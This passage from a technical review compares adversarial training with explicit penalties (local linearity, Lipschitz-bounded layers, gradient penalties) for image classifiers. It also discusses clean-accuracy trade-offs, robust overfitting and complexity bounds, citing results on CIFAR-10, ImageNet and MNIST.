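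The local-linearity penalty of Qin and colleagues did better than their adversarial training on both data sets, but it still needs an inner search. At each update, training takes a few gradient steps to search for the perturbation where the linear approximation is worst. On ImageNet, two steps were enough, compared with 30 for adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. On CIFAR-10, a version that penalized only the approximation error had 44.5% robust accuracy with two search steps, while two-step adversarial training fell to 0%.

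On CIFAR-10, which method was more robust depended on the attack. Under PGD aimed at any wrong class, adversarial training had slightly higher robust accuracy, at 55.3% against 55.0% for the penalty. When the attack tried each wrong class in turn, robust accuracy fell to 49.8% with adversarial training and 52.8% with the penalty. AutoAttack later gave 52.84% for the penalized network, almost exactly the published figure. On ImageNet at a radius of 16/255, both methods had only about 6% robust accuracy, and the penalty reduced clean accuracy by 13 points more than adversarial training did.

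Other researchers keep the attack and use such penalties to support it. For example, *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) adds a local-linearity penalty to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### Networks with bounded Lipschitz constants

Roth and colleagues found that penalizing the norms of the layers added almost no robustness in their CIFAR-10 experiments. To check whether their estimates of the norms were too crude, they ran ten iterations of the power method per update instead of one, but this made no difference.

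A stricter approach builds every layer so that it cannot increase the distance between two inputs, which gives the whole network a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The margin by which the correct class outscores the others then guarantees a radius around each correctly classified image within which the prediction cannot change. Prach and Lampert's *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) reported 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with this approach. The share of images that were both correctly classified and provably robust was 64.0% at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, 49.0% at 108/255 and 23.7% at 1.

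For comparison, the AutoAttack study tested an adversarially trained network with 88.7% clean accuracy and 67.7% robust accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, slightly larger than 108/255. That robust accuracy may be too high because it was measured against only some attacks, whereas a proven figure covers every possible attack and may be too low. This does not affect the large difference in clean accuracy.

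*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) attributes such losses to layer-by-layer limits that are tighter than robustness requires. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalizing a bound on the network's curvature as well. When each layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this bound is the sum of the bounds for the individual layers.

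### The comparison in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has improved since most of these trials. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues reported 73.7% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.7% clean accuracy in 2024, using a very large network and many artificially generated images. Adversarially trained networks still led RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, in 2025. The 2018 and 2019 comparisons therefore show how penalties performed against the adversarial training of their time. A fair comparison today would need to use the same network and data for the penalty as for adversarial training.

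The 2026 Householder paper, by Johnson and Rim, tests a penalty computed without differentiating with respect to the input. The method uses the pattern of active ReLUs to find directions in which the network is sensitive, and penalizes the network's response along them. On MNIST, it matched 3-step adversarial training for perturbations of up to 2% of the image's Euclidean length, and 40-step training for perturbations of up to 1.2%. It required about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps, while 40-step training required 8.7 times as much as the penalty. But these perturbations are so small that the methods had little room to differ. Even an ordinary network kept 88.4% accuracy when the perturbations were 7.5%.

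*ExGrad* (2026) shows that the attack used for evaluation still matters. Its method is a variant of adversarial training that subtracts the gradient of the loss on clean data, up to a limit set by a radius. On CIFAR-10, the largest radius tested gave 59.2% accuracy under 20-step PGD but lower accuracy under AutoAttack than smaller radii did, so testing only with PGD would have led to choosing the wrong radius.

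### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

The second test is whether adversarial training improves performance on ordinary data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that it lowered the clean test error of a maxout network on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. With a larger network and a different stopping rule, the average error over five runs was 0.78%. The first improvement amounts to 10 of the 10,000 test images, so it is weak evidence by itself.

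Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, varied the number of training samples and found that adversarial training raised accuracy on unperturbed inputs when samples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but lowered it when there were more. Ordinary regularization penalties can have the same effect, because they help most when data are scarce, and a penalty of fixed strength can become too strong as data accumulate.

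Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) obtained a gain at much larger scale in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They trained EfficientNet-B7 on both clean and perturbed ImageNet images, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. The method depends on a change to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using their mean and variance. These statistics differ between clean and perturbed images, so the network keeps separate statistics for each and uses only those for clean images after training. The method was meant to improve recognition rather than resistance to attack, and the gain does not carry over to ordinary adversarial training, which uses only perturbed images.

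### When it lowers clean accuracy

At the usual perturbation radius on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by several percentage points. In the experiments of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a wide network's clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 87.3%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that some data distributions make a drop in clean accuracy unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" gives an example in which one feature matches the label 95% of the time and many others are each very weakly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. The sign of their average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 0.06 reverses all these weak correlations, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. The first feature is either −1 or 1, so a shift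 of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

More generally, they showed that a classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy on such data has at most 19% robust accuracy. But an ordinary penalty can also lower clean accuracy. Suppose we minimize the average hinge loss plus 0.06‖w‖_1, the ℓ1 penalty that matches this attack. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.06 to the penalty and lowers the average hinge loss by at most 0.03, so all 10,000 of those weights are set to zero. The resulting classifier uses only the first feature, and its clean accuracy falls to 95%. A drop in clean accuracy therefore does not refute the regularization account, because a penalty that is too strong for the task would have the same effect.

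Experiments with explicit penalties show a similar trade-off. When Finlay and Oberman made their penalty ten times stronger on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 91.0% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 29.6% to 41.3%. TRADES, Zhang and colleagues' method, combines adversarial training and explicit penalties by penalizing the largest change an attack can find in the network's predictions. In *ExGrad*'s CIFAR-10 experiments, tripling the weight of this penalty lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised accuracy under PGD from 50.2% to 53.1%.

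### A wider generalization gap

Too strong a penalty normally makes a model fit its training data less well. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2019) points out that the CIFAR-10 results do not follow this pattern. The table gives the accuracies the paper lists for a wide network.

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy on training images | 100% | 100% |
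| Clean accuracy on test images | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy on training images | – | 100% |
| Robust accuracy on test images | 3.5% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training widened the gap in clean accuracy from 4.8 to 12.7 points. A fixed penalty that simply stopped the network from fitting its data cannot explain this, but a penalty that fades as the fit improves could. The penalties derived from adversarial training for linear models fade in this way.

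The 2019 paper and a 2020 sequel, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, attribute the loss to a shortage of data. Even correctly labeled extra samples can make a model worse if there are too few of them. For example, suppose the true weights in a linear regression are (0, 2) and the training data determine neither weight. Training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is (0, 0). Adding a sample at (1, 1) with its correct target, 2, changes the solution to (1, 1). If the two features have means of zero and variances of 9 and 1, the expected squared error on new data rises from 4 to 10. With enough samples to determine both weights, the error would be zero.

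In this account, more data should reduce the loss of clean accuracy, and unlabeled images can help because a trained network can label them approximately. Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images to CIFAR-10 in 2019. In the AutoAttack test, their network had 89.7% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.1% and 44.0% for the standard adversarially trained network. The 93.7% clean accuracy of the 2024 network trained on generated images is consistent with this account, although that network was also much larger.

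### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training can lead to overfitting in robust accuracy. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, tracked robust accuracy through long training runs. Robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while it kept rising on the training images. They named this robust overfitting and found it on several data sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is separate from the catastrophic overfitting described earlier.

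Stopping adversarial training near its peak robust accuracy matched the gains that many newer methods, including TRADES, had reported over standard adversarial training. With early stopping and a larger network, Rice and colleagues reached 53.4% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, slightly above the 52.8% of the local-linearity penalty, which had outperformed adversarial training in the original comparison.

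Rice and colleagues also tried adding ℓ1 and ℓ2 weight penalties and several kinds of data augmentation, but none did better than early stopping alone. Robust overfitting suggests that adversarial training does not provide all the regularization a network needs. It is still compatible with a penalty on the gradients at the training samples, because such a penalty can itself overfit. In the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, input gradients shrank only on the training images. But robust overfitting does count against the idea that such a penalty ensures good performance on new data.

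Later work found other ways to reduce robust overfitting. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that activation functions with low curvature largely prevent it, which standard regularization had failed to do. In 2023, Wang and colleagues found that it almost disappeared when they trained on a million or more generated images, which supports the view that a shortage of data causes it.

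### Complexity under attack

In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) gave a theoretical reason to expect a larger generalization gap under attack. They compared the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers, a measure of how well they can fit random labels, with and without an ℓ∞ adversary.

The adversary lowers each margin by ε‖w‖_1. To compute the complexity, one multiplies each sample's margin by a random sign and asks how large the average can become. The term ε‖w‖_1 is the same for every sample, so the signs multiply it by their own average, which is typically of size 1/√m for m samples. When the signs favor a small ‖w‖_1, the best choice for this term is zero, and when they favor a large one, it is the largest value allowed. The term can therefore add up to about

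0.4 · ε · (largest allowed ‖w‖_1)/√m

to the complexity. If the weights have a Euclidean length of at most A, the largest possible ‖w‖_1 is A√d, where d is the number of features. The added complexity can then grow with the square root of the dimension. If the limit is on the ℓ1 norm itself, the added term does not depend on d. Yin and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows at the same rate, so the dependence on dimension is real and not a result of a loose proof. In their experiments, an ℓ1 penalty narrowed the gap in adversarial error.

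How much this matters depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input has length 1, the added term grows with the number of features d, and is about 0.4 times the ordinary complexity when d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. But in images, input length also grows with the square root of the number of pixels. If a typical pixel value is 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the added term is only about 2.5% of the ordinary complexity at any resolution. So for linear classifiers with a Euclidean limit, the theorem does not predict the large gaps seen on CIFAR-10.

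The theorem also compares the same set of classifiers with and without an attack. Adversarial training may lead to smaller weights, which would reduce the complexity, so the theorem does not rule out a regularizing effect.

### Telling the explanations apart

There are two main explanations for the drop in clean accuracy. The penalty may be so strong that the classifier stops using features that are useful but easy to attack. If so, clean accuracy should also fall on the training images, and adding data at a fixed ε should not remove the drop. Alternatively, there may be too little data to learn a function that is both accurate and robust. In that case, the network can still fit its training images, and the drop should shrink as data are added. The CIFAR-10 results for wide networks fit the second explanation better, but the first could apply to a network too small to fit the perturbed images.

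Neither pattern shows whether an explicit penalty would have the same effect. A direct test would train pairs of networks on subsets of different sizes, using attacks for one network in each pair and a penalty on the gradient or the Jacobian for the other. It would adjust the strength of the penalty until both networks had the same average gradient norm on the training images. If adversarial training acts only through this penalty, both networks should lose the same amount of clean accuracy at every sample size, and the gap between training and test accuracy should change in the same way.

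Roth and colleagues came close to this test in their CIFAR-10 experiments. They also trained networks on mixtures of the two objectives, moving gradually from adversarial training to the Jacobian penalty, and took the results as further evidence that the methods are equivalent. But they chose the penalty strength to equalize clean test accuracy, so their comparison could not show whether the two methods lose clean accuracy for the same reason.
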